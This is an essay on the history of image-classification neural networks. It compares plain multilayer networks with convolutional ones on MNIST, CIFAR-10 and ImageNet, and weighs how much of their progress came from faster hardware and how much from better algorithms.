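The networks in *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, from January 2011, keep most of the 2010 training method, including online training and freshly distorted digits for every pass, but they alternate convolutional layers with max-pooling layers. A max-pooling layer divides each filter's output into small squares and passes on only the largest number in each. This shrinks the image and makes the exact position of a stroke matter less.

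Convolutional networks made fewer errors on MNIST when they had more layers. A network with two convolutional layers and nothing else before the output made 102 errors. Adding a fully connected layer of 150 neurons cut this to 55, and adding a third convolutional layer as well cut it to 38. The largest network had six convolutional layers and made 35 errors, the same number as the best plain network.

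The convolutional network also learned quickly, with a test error of 2.42% after one pass, 0.97% after three and 0.48% after 17. The plain networks took 20 to 30 passes to get below 1%. However, the number of passes is not a fair measure of training time, because one pass through a deep convolutional network can take longer.

The group also set records on two collections of photographs. NORB consists of stereo pictures of toys, with only five different toys per class in the training set. The distortions that had worked well for digits made the results worse on NORB, presumably because bending an image does not reproduce how a solid object looks from another angle. Small shifts helped, and so did a fixed layer of filters that bring out contrast. Together they lowered the average error from 7.86% to 2.53%. The earlier record was 2.87%. The errors of individual networks ranged from 1.72% to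 3.69%.

CIFAR-10 is a harder set of 60,000 colour photographs, 10,000 of them for testing. Each is 32 by 32 pixels and belongs to one of ten classes, such as birds or planes. The objects are often off-centre or cut off, and the backgrounds vary. Small shifts lowered the average error from 28.87% to 20.26%, and larger networks lowered it to 19.51%, just below the previous best of 20.40%.

Committees did better still. In *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012) trained 35 convolutional networks on MNIST, five for each of the seven digit widths that the plain committee had used. The committee of all 35 made 23 errors, compared with 31 for the seven plain networks. This is weak evidence that convolution gives a more accurate committee, because the ratio is only 8/√54, or 1.1, by the stricter test used earlier for the MNIST records, and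 because the convolutional committee had five times as many members.

On photographs, there was no plain network to compare with the convolutional ones. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) reports that a committee of 25 convolutional networks misread 0.54% of a set of German traffic signs, while people misread 1.19%. On CIFAR-10, single networks averaged 15.91% error and a committee of eight reached 11.21%. Schmidhuber counts AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest, as a network of the same general type.

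### What the built-in structure saved

The 2012 digit networks are the best comparison for the plain network because Cireşan and colleagues specify the exact layers. These layers determine the number of weights and the amount of arithmetic, if each filter in the second layer takes input from all 20 filters in the first.

| Layer | Weights | Positions where they apply | Multiplications per image |
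|---|---|---|---|
| 20 filters of 4 by 4 pixels | (16 + 1) × 20 = 340 | 26 × 26 = 676 | 229,840 |
| 40 filters of 5 by 5 | (20 × 25 + 1) × 40 = 20,040 | 9 × 9 = 81 | 1,623,240 |
| 150 fully connected neurons | (360 + 1) × 150 = 54,150 | 1 | 54,150 |
| Output | (150 + 1) × 10 = 1,510 | 1 | 1,510 |
| Total | 76,040 | | 1,908,740 |

The second layer has about a quarter of the weights (again counting biases) but accounts for 85% of the multiplications, because each of its weights is used at 81 places. Convolution therefore reduces the number of weights far more than the number of multiplications.

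| | Plain network, 2010 | Convolutional network, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 12.1 million | 76,000 |
| Multiplications per image, forward pass | 12.1 million | 1.9 million |
| Passes | about 2,300 | about 800 |
| Operations in training | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ | 5.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Training time | 114.5 hours | almost 14 hours |

The training times are not directly comparable, because the convolutional networks probably ran on newer cards. On the GTX 480 that the group had by 2011, the plain network would have taken about 62 hours at top speed, so the saving in time is closer to a factor of four than eight. The time saved is smaller than the arithmetic saved because small networks leave much of a graphics card idle.

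The table below shows how many errors each kind of network made. The plain networks are the seven from the 2011 committee of Cireşan and colleagues, one for each width. The convolutional figures are averages of five.

| Width of the digits in pixels | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | Original | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 52 | 45 | 44 | 49 | 36 | 38 | 35 | 43 |
| Convolutional | 52 | 44 | 43 | 40 | 40 | 39 | 47 | 44 |

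Individually, the convolutional networks were no more accurate than the plain network. On digits of the original width, the plain network made fewer errors than any of the five convolutional networks, which made between 40 and 53. Built-in knowledge of images reduced the number of weights and the amount of computation in this case, but a plain network trained on enough distorted digits could be as accurate without it.

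The saving would have mattered a great deal on an older computer. At LeNet-5's 1998 training speed, one of the 2012 convolutional networks would have taken 12 to 18 months to train, and the plain network 19 to 28 years. Cireşan and colleagues saw little improvement after 500 passes, so eight to twelve months might have been enough for the convolutional network. A factor of 18 equals about ten years of processor improvement at the pace of the decade before 2010. On the Sun workstation of 1989, however, even the convolutional network would have taken about 70 years.

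### Plain networks on photographs

A convolutional layer is a special case of a plain one. Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023), in *Scaling MLPs*, illustrate this with an image of two rows and three columns, x₁ to x₆, and a filter of 2 by 2 weights, f₁ to f₄. The filter fits in two places, which gives two neurons:

f₁x₁ + f₂x₂ + f₃x₄ + f₄x₅

f₁x₂ + f₂x₃ + f₃x₅ + f₄x₆

Two neurons in a plain layer would have 12 independent weights. Convolution sets four of them to zero and makes the other eight share four values. So for any convolutional network there is a plain network that computes exactly the same thing. The difficulty is training a plain network to find such weights from examples.

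Plain networks have difficulty matching convolutional ones on CIFAR-10. In *How far can we go without convolution*, Lin, Memisevic and Konda (2015) tried to improve plain networks and identified a problem with rectifiers, whose output is often zero. If a neuron outputs zero for 80% of the images, the weights leading into it learn from only the other 20%. This does little harm in a convolutional network, which applies each weight to thousands of patches per image, but a plain network uses each weight only once per image.

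To remedy this, they put a narrow layer of 1,000 neurons, with no squashing curve or rectifier, between layers of 4,000. Error signals pass through the narrow layer undiminished, and connecting two layers of 4,000 through it takes half as many weights as connecting them directly. They also used unsupervised pre-training.

Lin and colleagues' best network had an error rate of 30.4% when trained without distorted images, compared with about 36% for the best earlier method that ignored the arrangement of the pixels. Adding flipped, rotated and shifted copies of the photographs reduced the error to 21.4%, still slightly worse than the Lugano group's convolutional networks of early 2011. Lin and colleagues estimated that their network remained about 10 percentage points behind a well-trained convolutional network.

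They also pointed out that training a network on distorted images makes it depend on how the pixels are arranged. A program needs information about which pixels are neighbours to shift or rotate a picture, and the network learns some of this information from the results. The plain network of 2010 learned a good deal about images in this way from its 138 million distorted digits.

### Which part of the structure matters?

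The small patches and shared weights of a convolutional network rest on two assumptions about images, which *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) calls locality and translational invariance. Neyshabur (2020), in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, separated the two by building three versions of the same network: one convolutional, one with the same local connections but separate weights for every position, and one fully connected. A shallow design began with one convolutional layer and a deep one with eight, each followed by two fully connected layers. All of them trained on distorted images.

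| Network | Weights (millions) | Error after 400 passes | Error after 4,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep, convolutional | 1.45 | 11.2% | 10.2% |
| Deep, local | 3.42 | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Deep, plain | 256 | 35.2% | 36.4% |
| Shallow, convolutional | 138 | 15.9% | 13.0% |
| Shallow, local | 147 | 18.5% | 14.1% |
| Shallow, plain | 256 | 27.2% | 21.4% |

Most of the benefit came from locality. After 4,000 passes, the shallow local network was about one percentage point behind the convolutional one, and the plain network was another seven points behind. Longer training helped the shallow plain network considerably but did not help the deep one, which performed worst. On MNIST, by contrast, plain networks with five and nine hidden layers did very well.

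Going by its layer sizes, the deep convolutional network needs about 11.7 million multiplications per image, compared with 256 million for the plain networks. The shallow plain network trained for 4,000 passes therefore used about 220 times as much arithmetic as the deep convolutional network trained for 400, and still made nearly twice as many errors. On digits, 18 times as much arithmetic was enough for a plain network to match a convolutional one.

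Neyshabur then tried to get a plain network to learn local connections by itself. β-LASSO, the method used, pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each update and sets any that fall below a threshold to exactly zero. This lowered the shallow plain network's error from 21.4% to 14.8%, close to the local network's 14.1%. The remaining weights in the first layer formed small local patches and were fewer than in the network with local connections built in.

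This is the best result among those compared here for a plain network trained only on CIFAR-10, and the improvement came from a new idea, without more passes or a larger network. It is less clear that the network discovered locality without help, because the distorted training images again carried information about which pixels are neighbours, and Neyshabur tuned the pull towards zero separately for the layer that replaces the convolution.

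*The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (Mori and Weber, 2026) is a theoretical study of a simple artificial task in which one network learns to reproduce the outputs of a fixed convolutional network. If the inputs at P positions are unrelated, a network with shared weights learns exactly P times faster than one with separate weights, and otherwise goes through the same stages. Using the right patch size helps less. With D numbers at each position, a network with the right patch size needs a number of examples proportional to D, while one with larger patches needs a number proportional to D log D.

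This seems to contradict Neyshabur's finding that locality matters more. Correlations between neighbouring parts of a photograph may be part of the explanation, since Mori and Weber found that such correlations can reduce the advantage of sharing weights. With correlated inputs and a learning rate tuned for each network, separate weights did better early in training and shared weights did better later. However, their model uses random numbers instead of pictures and is far simpler than either of Neyshabur's designs. They also cite a proof by other researchers that on some tasks a plain network needs quadratically more examples than a convolutional one, so if a convolutional network needed a thousand, a plain one could need on the order of a million.

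Adding a little convolutional structure to a plain network can make it less accurate. In *Interpolated-MLPs*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2024) trained a plain and a convolutional network side by side and, after every pass, mixed some of the convolutional weights into the plain network. The plain network's error on CIFAR-10 was 41.6% with no mixing, 48.5% with 1% mixed in at each pass, and 37.9% with full replacement. They suspect that the two networks were converging on different solutions, so a blend was worse than either. Their convolutional network was weak because its layers had to match the plain network's in size.

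### Plain networks with 12 million photographs

Bachmann and colleagues tested whether enough scale can make up for a lack of built-in structure. They first trained plain networks only on the standard collections, for up to 5,000 passes with distorted images. They then trained larger networks for 800 passes on ImageNet-21k, which has about 12 million labelled photographs in 11,000 classes, and afterwards briefly on each of the smaller collections. ResNet18, the convolutional network in the last row, learned only from the smaller collections. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and ImageNet here means the usual version with 1,000 classes.

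| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, no extra photographs | 24.6% | 49.6% | 68.3% |
| Plain, after ImageNet-21k | 5.8% | 20.0% | 56.7% |
| The same, averaging over 100 crops of each test image | 4.5% | 17.4% | 48.5% |
| ResNet18, no extra photographs | 6.8% | 24.4% | 30.3% |

The extra photographs cut the plain network's error on CIFAR-10 to less than a quarter. It then did slightly better than ResNet18, which was not trained on those 12 million photographs. On ImageNet it remained far behind, perhaps partly because it used pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, while ResNet18 used the full resolution. Averaging over many crops helped most on ImageNet, where objects are often off-centre, which suggests that the plain network had trouble finding them.

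Computing power was not a serious obstacle by 2023. The largest network had 124 million weights and took about 450 seconds per pass on a single graphics card. All 800 passes took 100 hours, slightly less time than the MNIST record had needed. At the same six operations per weight and image, the 2023 run took about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations, about 700 times as many as in 2010.

Distorted images were still necessary even with so many photographs. A somewhat smaller network trained on ImageNet-21k without distortions had 30.1% error on CIFAR-10, compared with 8.5% with them. That was worse than a plain network trained only on CIFAR-10 and distorted copies of it. The first-layer weights may explain why. With distortions, the weights became concentrated in small regions of the image as the number of photographs grew, whereas they stayed mostly shapeless without distortions.

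Bachmann and colleagues also measured how the error falls as computation C increases, and fitted a curve of the form

E(C) = a(b + C)^(−α) + E∞

where E∞ is the error that no amount of computation would remove. On CIFAR-100, α was about 0.25. Once C is large, halving the removable part of the error therefore takes 2⁴, or 16, times as much computation. The best way to spend the computation was mostly on more photographs, with their number growing as C^0.65 and the number of weights as C^0.35. For ten times the computation, that means about 4.5 times as many photographs but only 2.2 times as many weights. The models behind chatbots do best when both grow at about the same rate. A plain network on photographs needs data even more than it needs size.

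These networks were plain in having no built-in knowledge of images, but unlike networks of the 1980s, they used rectifiers or similar functions, a newer version of gradient descent, a step that rescales the signals in every layer, and connections that skip layers. The skip connections helped but were not essential. A version without them, with about as many weights as a smaller network that had them, reached 12.9% error on CIFAR-10 instead of 10.0%. Training also worked better with large batches than with small ones, in contrast to the online training used in 2010.

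### Why MLP-Mixer does not count

MLP-Mixer, a 2021 Google design often cited as evidence that multilayer perceptrons can compete on photographs, has more built-in structure than its name suggests. It cuts the image into square patches, applies the same small perceptron to every patch, and then uses another to exchange information between patches. Wu and colleagues count three kinds of built-in structure: the patches and the sharing of weights in each of the two mixing steps.

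Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way before training makes no difference to a plain network, but it would turn each of MLP-Mixer's patches into a random selection of pixels from all over the picture.

Sharing weights also increases the arithmetic per weight. Bachmann and colleagues compared a plain network of 67 million weights with a Mixer of 64 million, counting a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. The plain network needs 67 million operations per image, one for each weight. The Mixer needs 19 billion, because it reuses its weights for each of 256 patches. ResNet-152, a convolutional network with 60 million weights, needs 13 billion. For the same number of weights, a plain network therefore needs by far the least arithmetic, and the savings from convolution depend on how many fewer weights and training examples it needs.

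### Computing power or structure?

One view is that computing power is what matters, and that convolution is a shortcut that matters less as machines get faster. The evidence for this view is that a network with no image structure in its design went from about 25% error on CIFAR-10 to about 5%, using one graphics card for four days. The error fell smoothly as computation increased, so there is no obvious point at which plain networks stop improving.

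The case for convolutional structure is that it saves a great deal of arithmetic. It cut the arithmetic by a factor of 18 on digits, and on CIFAR-10 plain networks still fell short with 220 times as much. Plain networks also needed more than faster machines to close the gap. They needed 12 million photographs labelled by people, as well as distortions based on human knowledge of what can happen to a picture without changing its subject. *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* (2024) reports that convolutional networks can fit more examples per weight than plain ones even when the data are random, so their efficiency does not come only from being suited to photographs.

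On photographs, the case for structure is the stronger one, but it does not refute the thesis that computing power was the bottleneck, because convolution is an old idea. Cireşan and colleagues trace it to Kunihiko Fukushima's Neocognitron of 1980, and LeCun's group was training convolutional networks with backpropagation by 1989. Max-pooling followed in 1992. A researcher in the late 1980s with a computer from 2010 could have used it to train a convolutional network instead of a plain one.

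LeNet-5 gives an idea of what such a researcher could have gained. In 1998 it had 60,000 weights and made 80 errors when trained with distorted images. The convolutional networks of 2012 had only slightly more weights, 76,000, and averaged 47 errors on digits of the original width. They did about five times as many multiplications per image and made 40 times as many passes through the training set, so training them took about 190 times as much computation. The basic design had hardly changed, although elastic distortions and max-pooling must account for some of the improvement.

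On photographs, newer ideas probably mattered more. The Lugano group's single networks of 2012, which used almost entirely old techniques, had 15.9% error on CIFAR-10. ResNet18, with skip connections and other techniques from around 2015, had 6.8%. Nobody in these comparisons trained the older design with the same amount of computation and the same image distortions as the newer one, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the new ideas.

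## How have researchers read the result?

Cireşan and colleagues first presented the record as evidence that hardware matters more than new algorithms. Schmidhuber later used it mainly to argue that deep networks do not need pre-training. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio agree that faster computers helped revive neural networks, but they give other causes too. None of these researchers denies that computing power was short. However, a convolutional network from 2003 suggests that this was not the only shortage, and the 2010 experiment does not show otherwise.

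### Hardware against algorithms

Cireşan and colleagues began their conclusion by writing that computing power per euro had grown by a factor of 100 to 1,000 per decade, and that this progress "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". As evidence, they said that their plain network had beaten specialised designs, unsupervised pre-training and combinations of several classifiers.

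Convolution can be compared with hardware because it saves arithmetic. On digits it saved a factor of about 18, while the graphics card alone gave a factor of 40 and the previous decade of processor improvement another 20, so hardware contributed more. The benefit of distorted images can't be converted into an amount of computation in the same way. Small networks trained without them stayed at about 1.8% error, and there is no sign that more passes would have brought any plain network down to 0.35%. It is therefore hard even to state precisely the claim that hardware mattered more than distorted images.

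Cireşan and colleagues also wrote in the paper that the approach "obviously holds great promise for many visual and other pattern recognition problems". The results on photographs show that this prediction was right about the training method but wrong about the plain network.

Simard and colleagues had made a narrower claim about hardware in 2003. They ranked a large training set as most important and convolution second. They mentioned faster computers mainly to explain why some of the field's techniques were no longer needed. They had tried momentum, weight decay (a constant pull on the weights towards zero) and separate learning rates for different parts of the network, and found they needed none of them. They thought research had slowed because people believed that training a network took "arcane black magic".

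On this view, computing power can replace some ideas but not others. Cireşan and colleagues extended the argument by asking whether any of the "complexifications" of plain networks, including convolution, were necessary. None were necessary for digits, but Simard and colleagues' ranking has held up better for photographs.

### Schmidhuber's later accounts

Schmidhuber (2022), in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, recalls that before 2010 many researchers thought deep networks required pre-training. He quotes Hinton's remark in a 2007 talk that "nobody in their right mind would ever suggest" using plain backpropagation for them. According to Schmidhuber, the work in Lugano then showed that deep networks do not need pre-training "for important applications". That is a fair summary, and limiting it to important applications keeps the claim modest.

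He also quotes a reviewer who called the result a "wake-up call to the machine learning community". The phrase appears in several of his texts, but it is one anonymous reader's reaction. The sentence after it, "Today, everybody in the field is pursuing this approach", is true of training on graphics cards but not of plain networks, and pre-training has come back on a very large scale. Schmidhuber (2020) acknowledges this in *Deep Learning*, where he writes that the 2010 results "did not at all kill unsupervised learning" and gives pre-trained language models as an example.

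In a lecture, Schmidhuber said that by 2010 graphics cards were fast enough for deep networks that "seemed untrainable before". He was right to say "seemed", because Vieira and Barradas had used backpropagation networks with up to seven layers to classify complex data in 2003, as he mentions earlier in the lecture. Deep plain networks were therefore trainable some years before the record, though few people noticed.

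Schmidhuber (2021) writes in a note to *2011*, an anniversary essay about the group's convolutional networks, that the 2010 paper showed plain backpropagation is "sufficient to break benchmark records". This leaves out the distorted images, without which there would have been no record. His survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* is more exact. Its section on the result is headed "Plain Backprop (+ Distortions) on GPU Breaks MNIST Record".

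Schmidhuber makes his strongest statement about hardware in the same essay, writing that in 2011 and 2012 "the only really important CNN-related task was to greatly accelerate known techniques" (CNN stands for convolutional neural network). AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest, also used rectifiers and dropout. He accepts that both helped but says that neither was necessary for winning contests. His group's networks had won four image contests in a row before AlexNet's win, which gives his view some support. But those contests used different images, so they do not show how AlexNet would have done on ImageNet without rectifiers and dropout.

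The essay also describes a case where faster machines were not enough and the network's design had to change. Until 2015, deep networks had at most 20 to 30 layers. Then the Highway Network, developed by Schmidhuber's students, made it possible to train hundreds of layers by letting each layer pass its input on unchanged.

### "It's the Hardware, Stupid!"

Schmidhuber writes in his history that the recent successes of older algorithms "would have been impossible" without better hardware, which means that hardware was necessary but not that it was sufficient. In the next section, "Don't Neglect the Theory of AI Since 1931", he writes that putting simple mathematics to work on modern hardware took many clever algorithms.

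The revision of 29 December 2025, titled *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks*, keeps both sections but makes the role of hardware slightly more explicit elsewhere. Its sentence about 2010 now says that the group trained deep networks "on GPU", and a new sentence describes the convolutional networks of 2011 as "mostly about engineering & scaling up" insights from the previous millennium. The revision also dates the first use of backpropagation for neural networks to a 1982 paper by Paul Werbos and says that his 1974 thesis did not contain it. With either date, the method was available in the 1980s.

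According to Schmidhuber, computing has become ten times cheaper every five years since 1941. One can apply this rate to the training run of the 35-error network, which took 114.5 hours on a 2008 graphics card. The table compares the result with the workstation estimates based on measured speeds.

| Year | Time at the same price, by the five-year rule | Time on a typical workstation |
|---|---|---|
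| 1970 | 520,000 years | – |
| 1989 | 82 years | 1,300 years |
| 1998 | 16 months | about 10 years |

Schmidhuber complains that the method behind backpropagation, which Linnainmaa published in 1970, took four decades to win acceptance for deep networks. Hardware was overwhelmingly the obstacle in 1970, and nobody could have run this experiment in the first two of those decades. The later rows show that a smooth trend misses the sudden jump that graphics cards brought for this kind of calculation, so the delay in the 1990s was longer than general price trends would suggest.

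He sees 2010 as the second time that cheaper computers made backpropagation practical, after the 1980s. By 1985 computing was about 1,000 times cheaper than in 1970, and the better-funded laboratories had desktop computers. Rumelhart and colleagues could then show by experiment that backpropagation learns useful internal features.

Recurrent networks fit this pattern less well. They suffered even more from vanishing gradients, and Schmidhuber reports that his 1991 system used unsupervised pre-training to learn problems more than 1,000 steps deep. A few years later his group developed long short-term memory (LSTM), which carries information across many steps without letting the error signal fade. LSTM needed no pre-training, and Schmidhuber reports that it learned tasks the 1991 system could not. Both were new ideas that ran on the computers of the 1990s. Schmidhuber says faster machines later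 made such methods commercially useful.

### Hinton's list and the 2015 review

In talks in the 2010s, Hinton gave four reasons why backpropagation had disappointed people in the 1980s. Labelled datasets were thousands of times too small, and computers were millions of times too slow. Researchers had also chosen the starting weights badly and used the wrong kind of activation function, the curve that each neuron applies to its total input. The plain network of 2010 makes it possible to check each of these reasons on handwritten digits.

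| Hinton's reason | The 35-error network |
|---|---|
| Too little labelled data | 60,000 labelled digits, eight times as many as LeCun's group trained on in 1989, with 2,300 distorted versions of each |
| Slow computers | A graphics card about 100,000 times as fast as the 1989 workstation |
| Poor starting weights | A range that happened to suit layers of about 1,000 neurons |
| Wrong activation function | A stretched tanh, probably in use by 1989 |

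The network had far more data and computing power than anyone had in 1989, which fits the first half of the list. The last reason, about the choice of activation function, is only partly right for digits. Hinton favoured rectifiers, and this network did very well without them. But the logistic curve that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams used in 1986 was a poor choice for deep networks, as experiments on vanishing gradients showed.

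Better starting weights and a better activation function require no extra computing power, so a researcher in 1989 could have used both if somebody had worked out what to change. More data depended partly on computing power, because making distorted copies of the training images takes a clever program and training on them takes a fast machine. Computing power is therefore one of several shortages on Hinton's list. The 2010 experiment cannot show how much each contributed, because Cireşan and colleagues supplied them all together.

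LeCun, Bengio and Hinton gave another account in a 2015 review in *Nature*. According to a summary in the slides *deep learning*, researchers abandoned backpropagation because they expected it to get stuck in poor local minima. These are settings of the weights where every small change increases the error, although much better settings exist elsewhere. Unsupervised pre-training revived interest around 2006, and researchers later found that poor local minima are rarely a problem in practice.

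In this account, a mistaken belief held the field back. Slow computers may have helped that belief last by making it hard to test, but they did not create it. The review also concedes that pre-training turned out to be necessary only for small data sets. Cireşan and colleagues had said much the same in 2010. The two camps disagree less on the technical question than the tone of their exchanges suggests.

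Researchers disagree mainly over credit. Schmidhuber's *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* objects that the *Nature* paper's three authors point to their own work on pre-training since 2006 without making clear how much it resembled his recurrent system of 1991. The dispute matters for the experiment only if the 2010 network depended on the 2006 work. Technically it did not, because it used no pre-training. The earlier work may still have helped by drawing attention to deep networks. Cireşan and colleagues cite several papers on pre-training when explaining why they wanted to test whether plain deep networks would work.

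Graphics cards also helped pre-trained networks, so pre-training was not an alternative to fast hardware. According to the slides, the cards made speech recognition networks 10 or 20 times faster to train, and the review describes those networks as pre-trained.

### Ideas that pay off only at scale

Research on language models can help us think about how ideas and computing power combine. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that better algorithms had reduced the computation needed for a given level of performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the improvements responsible. They tested important ones in small models and could explain less than a factor of ten, and estimates from other papers brought the total to less than 100. Most of the remainder came from replacing LSTMs with transformers,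 the type of network behind today's chatbots. The advantage of transformers grows with scale, so small experiments understate it. When they included this effect of scale, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a factor of 6,930.

A little algebra shows why the advantage of one method can grow. Suppose the error of an old method falls with computation C as A × C^(−a), and that of a new one as B × C^(−b). To match what the new method achieves with C, the old one needs

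(A/B)^(1/a) × C^(b/a)

Dividing by C gives a saving proportional to C^(b/a − 1). If a and b are equal, the new method's saving is the same at every scale. If b is 10% larger than a, the saving doubles each time computation grows a thousandfold. A researcher with a small computer might measure almost no benefit and drop the idea.

Training on distorted digits seems to have helped more when networks trained for longer. In 1998, with 10 to 20 passes through the data, affine distortions removed 16% of the errors of a plain network with 1,000 hidden neurons. In 2003, with hundreds of passes and a slightly smaller network, they removed 31%, and elastic distortions removed 56%. The comparison is rough because the two studies differed in other ways. But it supports a subtler version of the case for hardware, in which slow computers can make a good idea look useless, and researchers who seem to have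 lacked ideas may partly have lacked computing power.

This argument also counts against explaining the result by faster hardware alone. If most of the benefit of a faster machine comes from ideas that exploit it, the machine would have achieved much less without them. Karpathy's reconstruction of the 1989 postcode network suggests the same, since extra training passes without new methods or data barely improved it.

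### Would another remedy have worked?

The 2010 result shows that a very fast computer was enough to bring an old method to 35 errors, given 60,000 clean digits and a good way to distort them. Computing power had not been the only shortage, because MNIST and elastic distortions also had to be developed. The result also gives little evidence about whether better ideas would have worked on slower machines. That has to be judged from networks that used such ideas without a graphics card.

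The convolutional network that Simard and colleagues trained on elastic distortions in 2003 had an error rate of 0.4%, or about 40 errors. On the stricter test used earlier for the MNIST records, the difference between 40 and 35 errors gives a ratio of only about 0.6, so chance could easily explain it. Simard and colleagues describe the layers in enough detail to count the multiplications for one image, including biases and assuming that every filter in the second layer takes input from all five in the first.

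| Layer | Calculation | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|
| 5 filters, each at 13 × 13 positions | 26 × 5 × 169 | 21,970 |
| 50 filters, each at 5 × 5 positions | 126 × 50 × 25 | 157,500 |
| 100 fully connected neurons | 1,251 × 100 | 125,100 |
| Output | 101 × 10 | 1,010 |
| Total | | 305,580 |

The 2003 paper on a convolutional network reports only that hundreds of passes through the training images were feasible. Even 1,000 passes through its 50,000 images, at six operations per multiplication, would take 9.2 × 10¹³ operations. The plain network of 2010 needed about 10¹⁶. The convolutional network, based on an idea from around 1980, had therefore achieved nearly the same accuracy with less than 1% of the arithmetic.

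The computers of 1998 could also have done this. At LeNet-5's training speed, 500 to 1,000 passes would have taken one to three months on a single processor, while a second workstation could have distorted the digits. LeCun's group had the data set, the type of network and the training method, but lacked elastic distortions and a reason to keep training for so long. But the same processor would have needed about ten years to train a plain network with 12 million weights.

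Whether computing power held the field back depends on what one thinks the field was trying to do. The computers of 1998 were powerful enough to read digits with very few errors, and researchers lacked only a short program for bending images. But those computers were not powerful enough to produce a plain network as accurate as the one from 2010.

A defender of the hardware view could reply that this calculation relies on hindsight, because few people would occupy a workstation for three months to test a distortion that had shown little promise in a three-day run. This objection is fair, and it is stronger for earlier years. The convolutional network would have needed 6 to 12 years on the Sun workstation of 1989, so better ideas alone would not have been enough then either.
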